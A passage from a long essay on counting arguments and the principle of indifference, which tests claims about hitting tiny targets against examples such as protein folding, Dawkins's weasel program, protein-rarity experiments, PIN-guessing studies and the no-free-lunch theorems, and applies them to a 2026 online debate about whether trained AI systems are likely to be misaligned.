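Norton concludes, more radically, that probabilities can't represent complete ignorance at all. Someone who knows nothing about a mixture of water and wine has no more reason to believe that the share of wine lies in one range than in another, even if one range contains the other. Probabilities can't behave like this, because if two separate ranges each have a probability of 1/4, the two together must have 1/2. Norton therefore represents complete ignorance by a neutral degree of support that we don't add when we combine possibilities.

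This removes the contradictions, since relabelling the outcomes no longer changes anything. It would also stop the defender from arguing from complete ignorance, because "the target will be hit" and "the target will be missed" would have the same neutral support. But neutral support gives little guidance to anyone who has to act, and people are seldom completely ignorant. The onlooker knew at least how many symbols were on the loaded die and that all but one of them bring disaster, and it would be strange to tell her that this is no reason to worry.

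A less drastic option is to replace the single probability with a set of probabilities. Someone unsure how to measure the cubes could say that the chance of a small one is between 1/8 and 1/2. Offered a ticket that pays £1 if the next cube is small, she would buy it for less than 12.5p, sell it for more than 50p, and do neither at prices in between. This represents her uncertainty honestly, though Norton regards such sets as an attempt to disguise that probability no longer applies.

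Very wide sets also respond slowly to evidence. Suppose someone's probabilities for a hypothesis run from 10^-30 to 0.5, and she then sees evidence a million times more probable if the hypothesis is true. The top of her range rises to 0.999999, but the bottom rises only to 10^-24. She has received 20 bits of evidence and still can't say whether the hypothesis is almost certainly true or almost certainly false.

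### Small on every reasonable measure

A defender can admit that no measure is uniquely correct and reply that step 2 requires only that the target be small on every reasonable measure. Suppose one geographer compares the distant planet's map with Earth's at 20 places and another does so at 100, and that land and sea are equally likely at each place. The baseline probability of a complete match is about 10^-6 for the first geographer and 10^-30 for the second. These probabilities differ by 24 orders of magnitude, but both geographers should expect the maps to differ unless something favours a match.

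To have an even chance of hitting the target, a process would need a filter strength of 18.9 bits if *p* is 10^-6 and 98.7 bits if *p* is 10^-30. Either way, anyone who expects a hit has to explain where a strong filter comes from, so the argument stands. But the disagreement about *p* matters once somebody proposes a particular filter. A process that multiplies the odds of a hit by a billion would make a hit nearly certain if *p* is 10^-6, but it would remain almost impossible if *p* is 10^-30.

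The argument fails if *p* ranges from 0.5 to 10^-30 across the reasonable measures, because the required filter strength then ranges from zero to 98.7 bits, and a hit might need no explanation. The ravens come close, with probabilities from 10^-271 to 10 per cent. Saying that most measures make the target tiny doesn't help, because "most" requires a way to count measures.

Shackel considers a version of this in which we give every measure equal weight and average the resulting probabilities. For Bertrand's three answers the average is 13/36, or about 36 per cent. But there are infinitely many measures of the chords, and no natural way to spread weight evenly over them, so choosing the weights raises the same problem as choosing a measure.

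Someone with reasons to trust some measures more than others can still average them, but the result depends heavily on the measure that gives the target the highest probability. Suppose she is 90 per cent confident in a measure that makes *p* 10^-30 and 10 per cent confident in one that makes it 0.5. Her overall probability is 5 per cent. She should still expect a miss, but a filter of 3.3 bits would give the target an even chance. To keep her overall probability below one in a million, she would have to give the second measure a weight of less than two in a million.

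The reply from robustness therefore depends on having good reasons, independent of the conclusion, to exclude measures that make the target large. Excluding a measure because it makes the target large would be circular. But we can reject a measure that gives the thief an even chance because it arbitrarily favours one code, and we can reject measures that conflict with what we know about how the outcomes arise.

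### The exchange of May 2026

The dispute over robustness came up in a discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026. Belrose and Pope had already used the paradoxes of indifference against counting arguments in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). The 2026 post uses Bertrand's chords to argue that "random" means nothing until we know how the sampling works. It suggests that reasoning about the space of an AI system's possible goals is like judging the size of countries from a flat map. Greenland looks almost as large as Africa on a Mercator projection, and describing minds in terms of goals may distort proportions just as badly.

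A commenter answered that the same problem arises in choosing how to spread our uncertainty, because almost none of the many ways to do so give a large share of the space to minds that value human happiness. The author replied that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments" and open to the same objections.

The reply is fair on this point, since a claim about almost all measures needs a measure of measures. But the commenter had another argument that doesn't depend on such a count. The post's argument isn't specific to human values, so it would apply equally to any other goal, such as filling the world with anime characters. The commenter asked whether we should put the chance of that at 50 per cent too. This resembles the case against giving the thief an even chance, because a measure that makes one goal likely can't also make all its rivals likely. The author agreed that 50/50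 would be wrong, but preferred not to assign any single number given such deep ignorance.

The commenter doubted that anyone could do without a number, and proposed a bet in which you receive a billion dollars if a superintelligent system doesn't kill everyone and pay one cent if it does. Anyone who accepts reveals something about their probabilities. The author conceded this, but said he was reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing as the odds moved further from even, much like someone with a set of probabilities.

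The commenter then suggested a definite space, the set of all possible settings of an enormous neural network's internal numbers. Of the settings that would produce a superintelligence, the commenter said, only a vanishingly small fraction would produce a friendly one. The author thought this a more reasonable starting point and answered with an example from biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishingly small fraction would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Yet legs are common among the intelligent animals that evolved.

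The claim about blobs is a counting argument too, and the author gave no measure for the space of DNA. If we accept it anyway, the example doesn't refute any of the four steps, because legs still have a tiny baseline probability and a selection process explains why they are common. But it does undermine the inference that a tiny baseline probability makes a miss likely even when a filter is known to be at work. The author's point was that we don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces systems that don't kill us.

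By this stage the author and the commenter were closer than their opening remarks suggested. The author allowed that counting arguments provide some evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train these systems. The commenter thought that nearly all the work lies in finding out how the details of training change the odds. In the commenter's example, which used admittedly made-up figures, a random network's odds of being friendly might be 1 to 10^9999, and training might still raise the probability to about 50 per cent.

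## The objection that natural processes hit small targets all the time

If training could turn odds of 1 to 10^9999 into an even chance, as in the commenter's made-up example, a tiny baseline probability would be a poor guide to what will happen. This is some critics' main objection. They grant that the target is small on every reasonable measure, but they think we can infer very little from the size of a space about whether a process will find something in it, because few natural processes try complete outcomes one at a time.

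Suppose a different lock has a hundred dials with ten digits each, so there are 10^100 possible codes, and each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit. A thief can set the dials one by one, so he needs at most 1,000 tries. If the dials didn't click, 1,000 tries would give him a 1 in 10^97 chance of opening the lock. Adding ten more clicking dials would multiply the number of codes by ten billion but add at most 100 tries.

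The clicks are a filter, and critics don't deny it. They argue that such filters are common, easy to overlook, and can work without anyone intending the result. Protein folding and evolution are their best examples, because scientists have found out how the filter works in each.

### How a protein finds its shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and most proteins work only after the chain has folded into a particular shape. Levinthal (1969), in *How to Fold Graciously*, pointed out that every atom in the folded molecule has its own place. The chain could bend in a vast number of other ways. In the usual version of his puzzle, a chain of 101 amino acids has 100 bonds that can each take three positions, which gives 3^100 shapes, or about 5 × 10^47. Real proteins fold in seconds or less, but a chain that tried ten trillion shapes a second would need about 10^27 years to try them all, and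 the universe is only about 10^10 years old.

Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, resolved the puzzle with a model simple enough to solve exactly. They call a bond correct if it has the position it takes in the folded protein, and incorrect otherwise. Each correct bond turns incorrect at a rate *k*₀, each incorrect bond turns correct at a rate *k*₁, and no bond affects any other. The chain has folded once all *N* bonds are correct at the same moment. For a long chain, the average time before this first happens is roughly

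τ ≈ (1 + *K*)^*N* / (*N* *k*₀), where *K* = *k*₀/*k*₁.

*K* is the ratio of the time a bond spends in incorrect positions to the time it spends in the correct one. Suppose a bond has ν incorrect positions, each with an energy *U* higher than the correct one. Then *K* = ν e^(−*U*/*kT*), where *kT* is roughly the energy of random thermal motion at temperature *T*. If *U* is zero, *K* equals ν, and the formula contains (1 + ν)^*N*, the number of possible shapes. With two incorrect positions per bond, this is Levinthal's 3^*N*.

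A small energy cost lowers *K* only modestly, but the formula raises 1 + *K* to the power of *N*, so the folding time collapses. Zwanzig and his colleagues set *N* at 100, ν at 2 and *k*₁ at a billion per second. With these values, the approximate formula gives:

| Energy cost of an incorrect position | Share of time each bond is correct | Average time to fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33 per cent | 8 × 10^28 years |
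| 1 *kT* | 58 per cent | 380,000 years |
| 2 *kT* | 79 per cent | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 *kT* | 91 per cent | about a millionth of a second |

The time without any bias is longer than 10^27 years because this chain changes shape more slowly than the one in the usual version. The value of *k*₁ is a guess, by the paper's own account, but changing it by a few factors of ten would move the energy needed for one-second folding only slightly above or below 2 *kT*.

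We can express the bias as filter strength. Picking out one shape from 3^100 takes 158.5 bits, but each bond needs only a slight preference. An energy penalty of 2 *kT* raises a bond's chance of being correct from 33 to 79 per cent, which is 1.24 bits, or 124 bits for all 100 bonds. The chain makes tens of billions of changes a second, and these tries supply the remaining 35 bits or so.

The model is too simple to describe a real protein. It gives the time when the chain first reaches the folded shape, not how long it stays there. With an energy penalty of 2 *kT* for each incorrect bond, all 100 bonds would be correct in only about 4 of every 100 billion observations. In real proteins, the parts help hold each other in place. *Levinthal's paradox* itself says that the model includes only one of the many energy effects involved in folding.

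Later research has kept the central idea. Karplus (1997), in *The Levinthal paradox*, describes how researchers replaced the picture of a random search with one in which a bias toward the folded shape acts across much of the range of possible shapes. Since the chain can reach the folded shape by many routes, it doesn't have to find one special pathway. Biologists now often picture the energies of the possible shapes as a funnel with the folded shape at the bottom. Rose, in *Protein folding*, adds that the paradox doesn't arise if we start from a chain that has already formed its local coils and strands. Describing the possibilities this way leaves a much smaller space to search.

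The funnel has to slope along most of its length. If every shape except the finished one had the same high energy, like a flat golf course with a single hole, nothing would guide the chain until it arrived, and it would have to search almost exhaustively, however deep the hole. The funnel helps the chain, and the lock's dials help the thief, because partly correct arrangements differ from completely wrong ones.

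Some amino acid chains have no energy slope to guide them to a stable shape. According to Plotkin and Wolynes (2003), if the temperatures of living things are very high for such molecules, only a small fraction of all amino acid sequences would be stable enough to fold. At low enough temperatures, every sequence would have a stable shape, but slow folding would then be the obstacle. Physics therefore explains how a suitable chain finds its shape, but not how organisms came to have suitable chains.

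### Aeroplanes and weasels

The astronomer Fred Hoyle thought that blind chance could not have produced life. In *The Intelligent Universe* (1983), he imagined a whirlwind passing through a junkyard that contained all the parts of a Boeing 747, and asked how likely it was to assemble one ready to fly. As Ebon Musings' *The Tornado in the Junkyard* notes, Hoyle was writing about the origin of life, and creationists later borrowed the image to attack evolution.

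Hoyle compared the whirlwind with the chance that some 2,000 proteins would form spontaneously, which he put at 1 in 10^40,000. This is a chance of 1 in 10^20 for each protein, multiplied together 2,000 times, which assumes that all of them must appear at once. A process that could keep each protein when it turned up would need only about 2 × 10^23 tries. Isaak (2004), in *Index to Creationist Claims*, gives the standard reply that evolution gradually modifies existing structures rather than assembling them from loose parts. This answers the creationists, but it is a weaker answer to Hoyle, because natural selection can keep improvements only once something is reproducing.

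The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated the difference with a computer program in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). The target is a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. With 26 letters and a space, there are 27^28 possible strings of that length, or about 10^40, so picking out the right one takes 133 bits. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take about 10^30 years to find the line by typing complete strings at random.

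His program instead starts with one random string and copies it many times, with occasional random errors. It keeps the copy that most resembles the target, however slight the resemblance, and then copies that one. Dawkins called this process *cumulative selection* because each generation starts from the best copy in the previous one. In the run he printed, the line appeared after 43 generations.

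Zwanzig and colleagues cite Dawkins's program as a clue to protein folding, though they describe a simpler version that never changes a correct letter. Their formula for this version gives about 105 generations of 28 keystrokes each, or roughly 3,000 keystrokes. Dawkins's rule allows correct letters to change again, but copies that lose a correct letter usually aren't selected.

Critics of evolution object that the programmer supplied the answer from the beginning, because the program compares every copy with the finished line. This is correct as a description of the program, and Dawkins said much the same. He called the model misleading in important ways because it judges each generation by its resemblance to a distant ideal. "Life isn't like that," he wrote, since natural selection favours only what helps an organism to survive or reproduce now. His later book *Climbing Mount Improbable*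 describes programs he considered more realistic, in which simulated spiders' webs compete to catch flies and nobody specifies the final web. William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, later developed the objection into a general claim about where successful searches get their information.

The weasel program therefore shows what cumulative selection can do if partial successes are rewarded, but not whether they are rewarded in nature. That depends on whether working proteins tend to have other working proteins nearby. An article in the review Inference counts the neighbours of a protein with 100 amino acids. Each amino acid could change to any of 19 others, which makes 1,900 possible single changes, but the genetic code allows one mutation to produce only about 1,000 of them. The whole space contains 20^100 sequences, or about 10^130, but a family of proteins can start to diversify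 if even one of those thousand neighbours works at least as well as the original.

### How rare working proteins are

Biologists have also tried to measure what fraction of possible protein sequences work. Keefe and Szostak (2001), in *Functional proteins from a random-sequence library*, made about 6 trillion different proteins, each a random chain of 80 amino acids, and looked for any that bound to ATP, a small molecule that cells use to carry energy. Each protein stayed attached to the RNA that encoded it, so the experimenters could copy the successful ones. They passed the proteins over a material carrying ATP, kept those that stuck, copied them and repeated the process.

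The search produced four new families of ATP-binding proteins, unrelated to each other or to any known protein. Brem (2001), in *Searching sequence space for ATP-binding proteins*, reports that 6.2 per cent of the proteins bound ATP after eight rounds. Keefe and Szostak estimated from this phase of the experiment that about one random chain in 10^11 has any given function. On these figures, the eight rounds multiplied the share of working proteins by about 6 billion, which makes this a 32.5-bit filter, or about four bits a round.

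The estimate may be too high. Brem notes that the proteins from those rounds seem to have used their attached RNA to help them bind, so 10^11 random chains without RNA might not include a single success. The best-studied of the new proteins also needs a high concentration of ATP to stay folded and dissolved, according to *Structural Insights into the Evolution of a Non-Biological Protein*. Szostak doesn't treat one in 10^11 as a large share. "Getting function from randomness is hard," he says in *Close to a miracle*, an article from the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology.

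In 2004, the biologist Douglas Axe published a far lower estimate, which advocates of intelligent design often cite. He worked backwards from an enzyme that protects bacteria by breaking down penicillin-like antibiotics. The Panda's Thumb's *Axe (2004) and the evolution of enzyme function* (2007), a critique on a blog about evolution, sets out his method:

1. Axe chose a part of the enzyme with 153 amino acids and made a weakened version that worked at 25 °C but failed at higher temperatures.
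2. He picked four clusters of ten amino acids and varied each cluster at random, while keeping the general pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions.
3. He grew bacteria carrying the variants on a low dose of antibiotic and counted the survivors. About 3 in 10,000 variants worked for two clusters and 1 in 100,000 for another. None worked for the remaining cluster, which put the rate there below about 2 in 100,000.
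4. He averaged these results into a tolerance of 0.38 per position and raised it to the power of 153, which gives about 1 in 10^64.

That figure applies only to sequences that already have the right pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions. Axe then allowed for the rarity of such patterns, and for other folds that might do the same job, and estimated that as few as 1 in 10^77 sequences of this size perform a given function.

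| | Keefe and Szostak | Axe |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Binding ATP | Breaking down an antibiotic well enough to keep bacteria alive |
| Length of chain | 80 | About 150 |
| Method | Testing random chains | Varying parts of one enzyme and extrapolating |
| Estimate | 1 in 10^11 | As low as 1 in 10^77 |

Part of the 66-order-of-magnitude gap comes from the difference in targets. Sticking to a molecule is usually easier than speeding up a chemical reaction, and Axe also required a longer chain with a stable fold. His method also magnifies small errors, because it multiplies together 153 copies of the same figure, the tolerance per position. If that figure were 0.5 instead of 0.38, the result of the multiplication would be 1 in 10^46, and at 0.7 it would be about 1 in 10^24.

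The Panda's Thumb argues that the figure of 0.38 is too low for a normal enzyme. A weakened enzyme is already close to failing, so a change that a healthy one would tolerate can disable it. Axe used a weakened enzyme because he expected a healthy one's tolerance for changes to hide the requirements for weak activity, and a newly evolved enzyme would probably be weak. But he still extrapolates from the sequences around one fragile enzyme to the entire space of sequences. Unrelated families of proteins break down the same antibiotics, and his allowance for other folds is also an estimate.

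Experiments similar to Axe's on two other proteins, each just over 90 amino acids long, gave estimates of 1 in 10^24 and 1 in 10^63. Direct searches, however, may count molecules that would be useless to any organism. The Panda's Thumb gives the published range as 1 in 10^10 to 1 in 10^63 and leaves the true value open.

This uncertainty matters a great deal for the first proteins. The Panda's Thumb calculates that 1,000 litres of pond water hold about 10^12 bacteria. If each produced one new sequence over several thousand generations, a function found in one sequence in 10^10 would almost certainly appear in the pond. If only one sequence in 10^77 had the function, blind sampling would almost certainly fail even if life had made 10^50 protein molecules, a high estimate.

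Once working proteins exist, overall rarity matters much less. Even by Axe's figures, roughly one allowed change in three at a typical position leaves his fragile enzyme working (a tolerance of 0.38). A population changing one position at a time would therefore meet many working neighbours, even though the same tolerance multiplied over 153 positions makes working sequences extremely rare. This shows that a tiny share of the space can still contain connected paths. It doesn't prove that evolution can reach any particular protein, because keeping an old function is easier than gaining a new one.

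### The comparison with creationism

Gyges argues in *Counting Arguments and AI* that people who expect advanced AI to kill everyone are repeating the creationists' mistake. Creationists count the possible arrangements of a protein, show that hardly any work, and conclude that nature could not have found one. Gyges compares this to saying that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. Evolution takes many short steps, and things that work tend to resemble other things that work. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96 per cent alike, so making one from the other is fairly easy, though making either from nothing is very hard.

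Gyges finds the same mistake in computer science, including in a common reading of the no-free-lunch theorems and in a 2024 paper by van Rooij and co-authors. They claim to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, and they estimate that a fifteen-minute conversation has about 10^270 possible situations. Gyges replies that almost all of these are nonsense that no sensible method would consider, and that a phone's autocorrect works without checking every possible string of letters.

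The essay is mainly a response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, however people trained it. Gyges thinks such confidence makes sense only if they imagine drawing a mind at random from an immense space. An untrained neural network is close to a random draw, and it produces noise. Developers instead train their systems on human data, start from systems they already have, and can study each one before building the next. Gyges compares the creationists' "God of the gaps" with a "doom of the gaps", which uses the size of an unexplored space in place of evidence about the systems people actually build.

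To show that the argument depends on random draws, Gyges quotes a 2013 passage in which Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence with randomly generated preferences would do nothing we'd find worthwhile. But that passage only covers the case where preferences are random. A reader can accept it and still ask how far training departs from a random choice, so the quotation alone doesn't show that Yudkowsky overlooked training. Gyges also objects, more convincingly, that the number of possible minds, often given as 2 to the power of a million, can't justify near-certainty about the few that developers might build.

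The essay's conclusion is more modest than its comparison with creationism suggests. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe, and accepts that careless developers could cause a disaster. Gyges also concedes that human data contains values that would be bad for humans, so learning from it doesn't guarantee a good result.

### What each side can claim

Defenders of the argument can reply that proteins and evolution are examples of it rather than exceptions. In both cases, somebody solved the puzzle by identifying a filter, as step 4 requires. Zwanzig and his colleagues say that Levinthal's estimate is essentially correct for an unbiased search. Levinthal himself correctly concluded that proteins don't find their shapes by searching at random. Hoyle was also right that a whirlwind doesn't build aeroplanes. The mistake was to treat chance assembly as the only alternative to design.

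Size still matters even with a filter. In the folding model, an energy penalty of 2 *kT* per incorrect position lets a chain of 100 bonds fold in about a second, but a chain of 200 bonds would take about 375 years. Raising the penalty to 3 *kT* would cut the longer chain's folding time to about nine milliseconds. Adding dials to the clicking lock slows the search far less. Whether a filter can still find the target in a larger space therefore depends on how the filter works, and critics go too far if they say that size is irrelevant.

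A defender can add that people notice the hits more than the misses. Keefe and Szostak found four new families of proteins, but nearly all of their 6 trillion random chains failed. Biologists also knew that proteins fold long before they could explain how, so they already had good evidence of a filter. Nobody has that kind of evidence for a process that hasn't yet run.

The critics have a fair point about what to believe before anyone has identified the filter. When *p* is tiny, the chance of a hit is about *cq*, where *c* is the probability that a filter is at work and *q* is the filter's chance of success. Making *p* a trillion times smaller barely changes the chance of a hit, unless the same change also makes the filter less effective. Failing to think of a filter is also a weak reason for making *c* small. In 1969, nobody could have pointed to a 2 *kT* preference at each bond, and such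 a preference would have looked unimpressive beside a number like 3^100.

Critics still have to show that the filter favors the target in question. Dawkins's program is a very strong filter for one line of *Hamlet*, but it will almost never produce a different line of the same length that someone names in advance. A protein chain likewise tends to fold into its own low-energy shape. If a chemist draws a complicated shape and then makes a random chain of 100 amino acids, she should expect the chain not to fold into that shape, even though it obeys the same physics as natural proteins. She should expect a match if she instead copies the sequence of a natural protein and draws the shape it usually takes.

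## Whether "it is not random" answers the argument

Step 4 asks for grounds for thinking that the process favours this target. The chemist who copies a natural protein has such grounds, because she can explain why her chain should fold into the shape she has drawn. Critics of the argument sometimes reply only that the process isn't random. If "random" means uniform, they are usually right, since few natural processes give every outcome the same probability. But a process can be very uneven and still favour something other than the target.

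### How many targets a process can favour

Suppose the possibility space is divided into *M* non-overlapping targets of equal size, and a process gives *k* of them a probability of at least *q* each. These probabilities can't add up to more than one, so *kq* ≤ 1, and *k* is at most 1/*q*.

For the four-digit lock, *M* is 10,000. However lopsided a process is, it can give an even chance to at most two codes:

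| Probability required (*q*) | Most codes that can have it | Share of all codes | Filter strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 1 in 5,000 | 12.3 bits |
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 bits |
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 1 in 100 | 6.6 bits |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 3.3 bits |

In general, a process can have a filter strength of *b* bits for at most one target in 2^*b*. The stronger the filter a hit requires, the fewer targets any one process can filter for strongly enough.

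The probabilities of all *M* targets add up to one, so their average is 1/*M* for any process. An observer who thinks a bias is as likely to favour one target as any other should therefore still assign the baseline probability to a hit, like the onlooker with the loaded die.

The bound is weak when there are only a few large targets. If we divide the codes by their last digit, there are ten targets, and two of them could each have an even chance. The bound also fails for targets that overlap, because a process can give a high probability to both "any code except 0000" and "any code except 0001". Finally, the bound doesn't rule out that a given target is among the favoured few, and a target that somebody picks because it is simple or familiar may be more likely than most to be one of them.

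Extra guesses loosen the bound only slightly. If a thief makes three guesses, the probabilities that he tries each code add up to three, so at most six codes can have an even chance of being tried. Feedback makes a much bigger difference, because the proof assumes that the process produces codes in the same way whichever code is right. At the lock with clicking dials, the clicks depend on the code, so the thief can open it whatever the code is.

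A critic can therefore answer the argument by showing which way the process is biased or how the target itself affects what the process does, but not just by saying that the process is not random.

### The codes people choose

People show a strong bias, for example, when they choose their own codes. In *A birthday present every eleven wallets* (2012), the computer scientists Bonneau, Preibusch and Anderson estimated how easily a thief could guess a bank card's four-digit PIN. They had no list of real PINs, so they started with substitutes, using about 1.8 million four-digit sequences from leaked passwords and 204,508 codes that people had used to unlock an iPhone app.

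In the leaked passwords, 1234 made up 3.7 per cent of the sequences, about 370 times its even share. The rarest sequence, 8439, appeared only ten times, about one-eighteenth of its even share. If we treat people's choices as the process and a named code as the target, that process has a filter strength of 8.5 bits for 1234 and about −4 bits for 8439.

Knowing only that people choose codes unevenly doesn't help a thief guess one. If he picks his guess by rolling a ten-sided die four times, he has exactly a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching whatever code the owner chose, so the pattern of people's choices makes no difference. If he is wrong about the pattern and guesses a rarely chosen code such as 8439, his chance is lower.

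To estimate which PINs people use, Bonneau and colleagues surveyed bank customers online, asking how they had chosen their PINs but not what the PINs were. Of the 805 respondents with four-digit PINs, about 64 per cent had one that was effectively random, often the one the bank had issued, and 23 per cent used a date. The researchers combined these answers with the pattern of iPhone codes. They assumed that a thief typically gets six guesses, because cash machines and shop payments count wrong guesses separately and each allows three before the card locks.

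| What the thief knows | Chance of success in six guesses | Filter strength |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how people choose | 0.06% | 0 bits |
| How people in general choose | 1.94% | 5.0 bits |
| The same, but the bank bans the 100 commonest PINs | 0.24% | 2.0 bits |
| How people choose, and the owner's birth date | 8.23% | 7.1 bits |
| The same, but the bank bans the 100 commonest PINs | 5.63% | 6.6 bits |

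A birth date helps a thief because the person born on that date also chose the code. For an owner born on 3 June 1983, the best first guesses are 1983, 6383, 0306 and 0603. A ban on common PINs removes most of the thief's advantage if he knows only people's general habits, but much less of it if he knows the owner's birth date. Looking up the owner's phone number would also help, since by the survey's figures about 4 per cent of people took their PIN from digits in a phone number.

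Even a bias with a known direction can be too weak. Bonneau and colleagues estimate that a thief who guessed PINs in the best possible order, but didn't know the birth date, would need about 3,000 guesses for an even chance of success, compared with 5,000 if every PIN were equally likely. Although he knows a good deal about how people choose PINs, he should still expect to fail with six guesses.

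### No free lunch

Computer scientists have a theorem about searches that do receive feedback. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), Wolpert and Macready consider a finite set of points, *X*, and a finite set of values, *Y*. A problem is a function *f* that assigns a value to each point, so there are |*Y*|^|*X*| possible problems. An algorithm, *a*, is a rule for picking the next point to examine, given the points already examined and their values. It never examines the same point twice. After *m* points, the search has produced a sequence of values, *d*. For any two algorithms, any *m* and any sequence *d*, the theorem states that

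Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂),

where each sum runs over every possible problem *f*. Any score that depends only on the values found will therefore have the same average for both algorithms.

Three boxes are enough to check this. Each box is empty (0) or holds a coin (1), which makes eight arrangements. A player may open two boxes. Anna always opens box 1 and then box 2. Ben uses feedback. He opens box 2 first, then opens box 1 if he found a coin and box 3 if he didn't.

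| Boxes 1, 2, 3 | Anna finds | Ben finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each of the four possible sequences appears twice in Anna's column and twice in Ben's, as the theorem requires. Each player finds at least one coin in six of the eight arrangements. If there is only one coin, only Ben finds it in box 3 and only Anna finds it in box 1.

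Häggström (2006), in *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems*, explains why feedback doesn't help here. Choosing evenly among all the arrangements is the same as tossing a separate fair coin for each box, so a searcher learns nothing about the unopened boxes from the opened ones. Häggström compares the theorem to looking for the ace of spades in a well-shuffled deck spread face down, where any order of turning over the cards is as good as any other. The theorem doesn't apply to the thief at the clicking lock, because a click means that a digit is right. If the lock's maker had wired the clicks at random, they would be useless to the thief.

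The usual objection is that real problems aren't an even sample of all possible problems. Wolpert and Macready agree, but they add that the existence of structure doesn't by itself justify using one algorithm over another. Someone has to know what the structure is and choose the algorithm to suit it. They also show that all algorithms still perform equally well on average across all the ways in which problems could be unevenly distributed.

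The boxes illustrate this too. Suppose there is at least one coin, and every box to the right of a coin also holds one. The possible arrangements are then (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Ben always finds a coin, while Anna misses in the first arrangement. If the rule ran from right to left instead, Anna would always find a coin and Ben would sometimes miss. A player who knows that one of these rules holds, but not which, has no reason to copy Ben rather than Anna. Once she knows which rule holds, she can do better than either by opening the box at the correct end first.

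Wolpert and Macready treat a search algorithm and the probabilities of the various problems as two arrows, and the algorithm performs well to the extent that the arrows line up. Decades of research on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, have produced algorithms that line up with the problems researchers care about. The last clause of step 4 requires the same alignment.

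### What the theorem implies about evolution

William Dembski, an advocate of intelligent design, used the theorem against evolution in his book *No Free Lunch* (2002). As Häggström reconstructs the argument, blind search could never find the DNA of a complex animal, and no other search can be expected to do better. Evolution must therefore fail unless something fitted the search to the problem beforehand.

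Häggström accepts the argument's point about blind search. There are roughly 10^1,800,000,000 DNA sequences of up to three billion letters, the length of the human genome, and he thinks the share that would produce a complex organism is at most about 1 in 10^1,000. He also accepts that evolution would fail if fitness were assigned to these sequences uniformly at random.

Häggström shows that similar DNA sequences have similar fitness far more often than they would if fitness were assigned to sequences at random. Under random assignment, changing one letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as writing a new genome at random, and would almost certainly produce no organism. Since people are born with new mutations, none of us would be alive. Häggström calls this similarity in fitness clustering, and it makes a search by small steps better than a blind one.

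His reply is much stronger than saying that evolution isn't random. He identifies how real fitness differs from the even average, gives evidence for the difference, and explains why it helps this kind of search. Dembski's argument holds only if there is no clustering.

*Wolpert's review of NFL* (2002) makes a different complaint. It calls Dembski's book "written in jello" because the argument is too imprecise for anyone to declare it right or wrong. Dembski never gives values for the quantities in the theorems. He also ignores the advantages that the theorems allow one algorithm to have over another. For example, one algorithm may beat another badly on a few problems and never lose to it by much, even though their averages are equal. Wolpert does concede that biology would face "a major mystery" if Dembski had shown that some search in nature outperformed all but a fraction 10^-50 of the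 alternatives.

Wolpert's main biological point is that species evolve together. When foxes become faster, different traits help rabbits survive, so rabbits aren't searching a fixed landscape. He says that recent results suggest the theorems fail in such cases. According to *Dembski and "No Free Lunch", Reprise* (2005), Wolpert later sent Dembski a paper on these results, and Dembski replied that his own work already covered them. Häggström, who sides with Wolpert about evolution, thinks it is easy to devise a version of the theorem for several species. He says that version would be irrelevant because, like the original, it would average over landscapes unlike the real one.

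### Who pays for the filter

Dembski has since relied on a more general claim. If evolution succeeds because fitness is clustered, he asks where the clustering came from. In *The Conservation of Information* (2006), he argues that good searches don't "magically materialize" and that finding one also takes a search. He asks whether this "search for a search" is any easier than the original one. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), Dembski and Marks, an electrical engineer, state that no algorithm beats random search on average without information about the particular problem. In their next paper, *The Search for a Search* (2010), they ask where a successful search gets its assistance.

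The slips of paper show what is right about this. Each slip lists two different codes, so there are 49,995,000 possible slips, and 9,999 of them, exactly 1 in 5,000, include the right code. A thief who draws a slip blindly and tries one of its codes succeeds with probability 1/5,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 10,000. A good slip multiplies his chance of success by 5,000, or 12.3 bits, but he has only a 1 in 5,000 chance of drawing one, so he does no better than if he had guessed a code directly.

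The same holds for any collection of searches whose average chance of success is *p*. At most a share *p*/*q* of them can succeed with probability *q* or more, because otherwise the average would exceed *p*. This arithmetic is sound, and the biologist Joe Felsenstein and his co-author Tom English don't dispute Dembski's theorems. Their *Fitness surfaces and searches* (2015) criticises a later paper by Dembski, Marks and Winston Ewert. When Ewert replied that they hadn't disagreed with any of its theorems, Felsenstein answered in *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (2015) that this missed the point, because he and English had denied that the paper showed evolution to be no better than blind search.

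The argument's first problem is the collection it assumes. The calculation for the slips assumes that the thief draws from all 49,995,000. A slip he finds in the owner's wallet is far more likely to contain the right code, because it comes from the things people write down and keep with their cards. The full collection of searches likewise includes procedures that ignore fitness and procedures that favour the unfit. Organisms that reproduce don't draw their way of searching from this collection, because those that survive and breed more leave more descendants. Häggström notes that nobody has proposed a physical mechanism that would assign fitness evenly at random, and that scientists rarely find such even distributions to be good models of nature.

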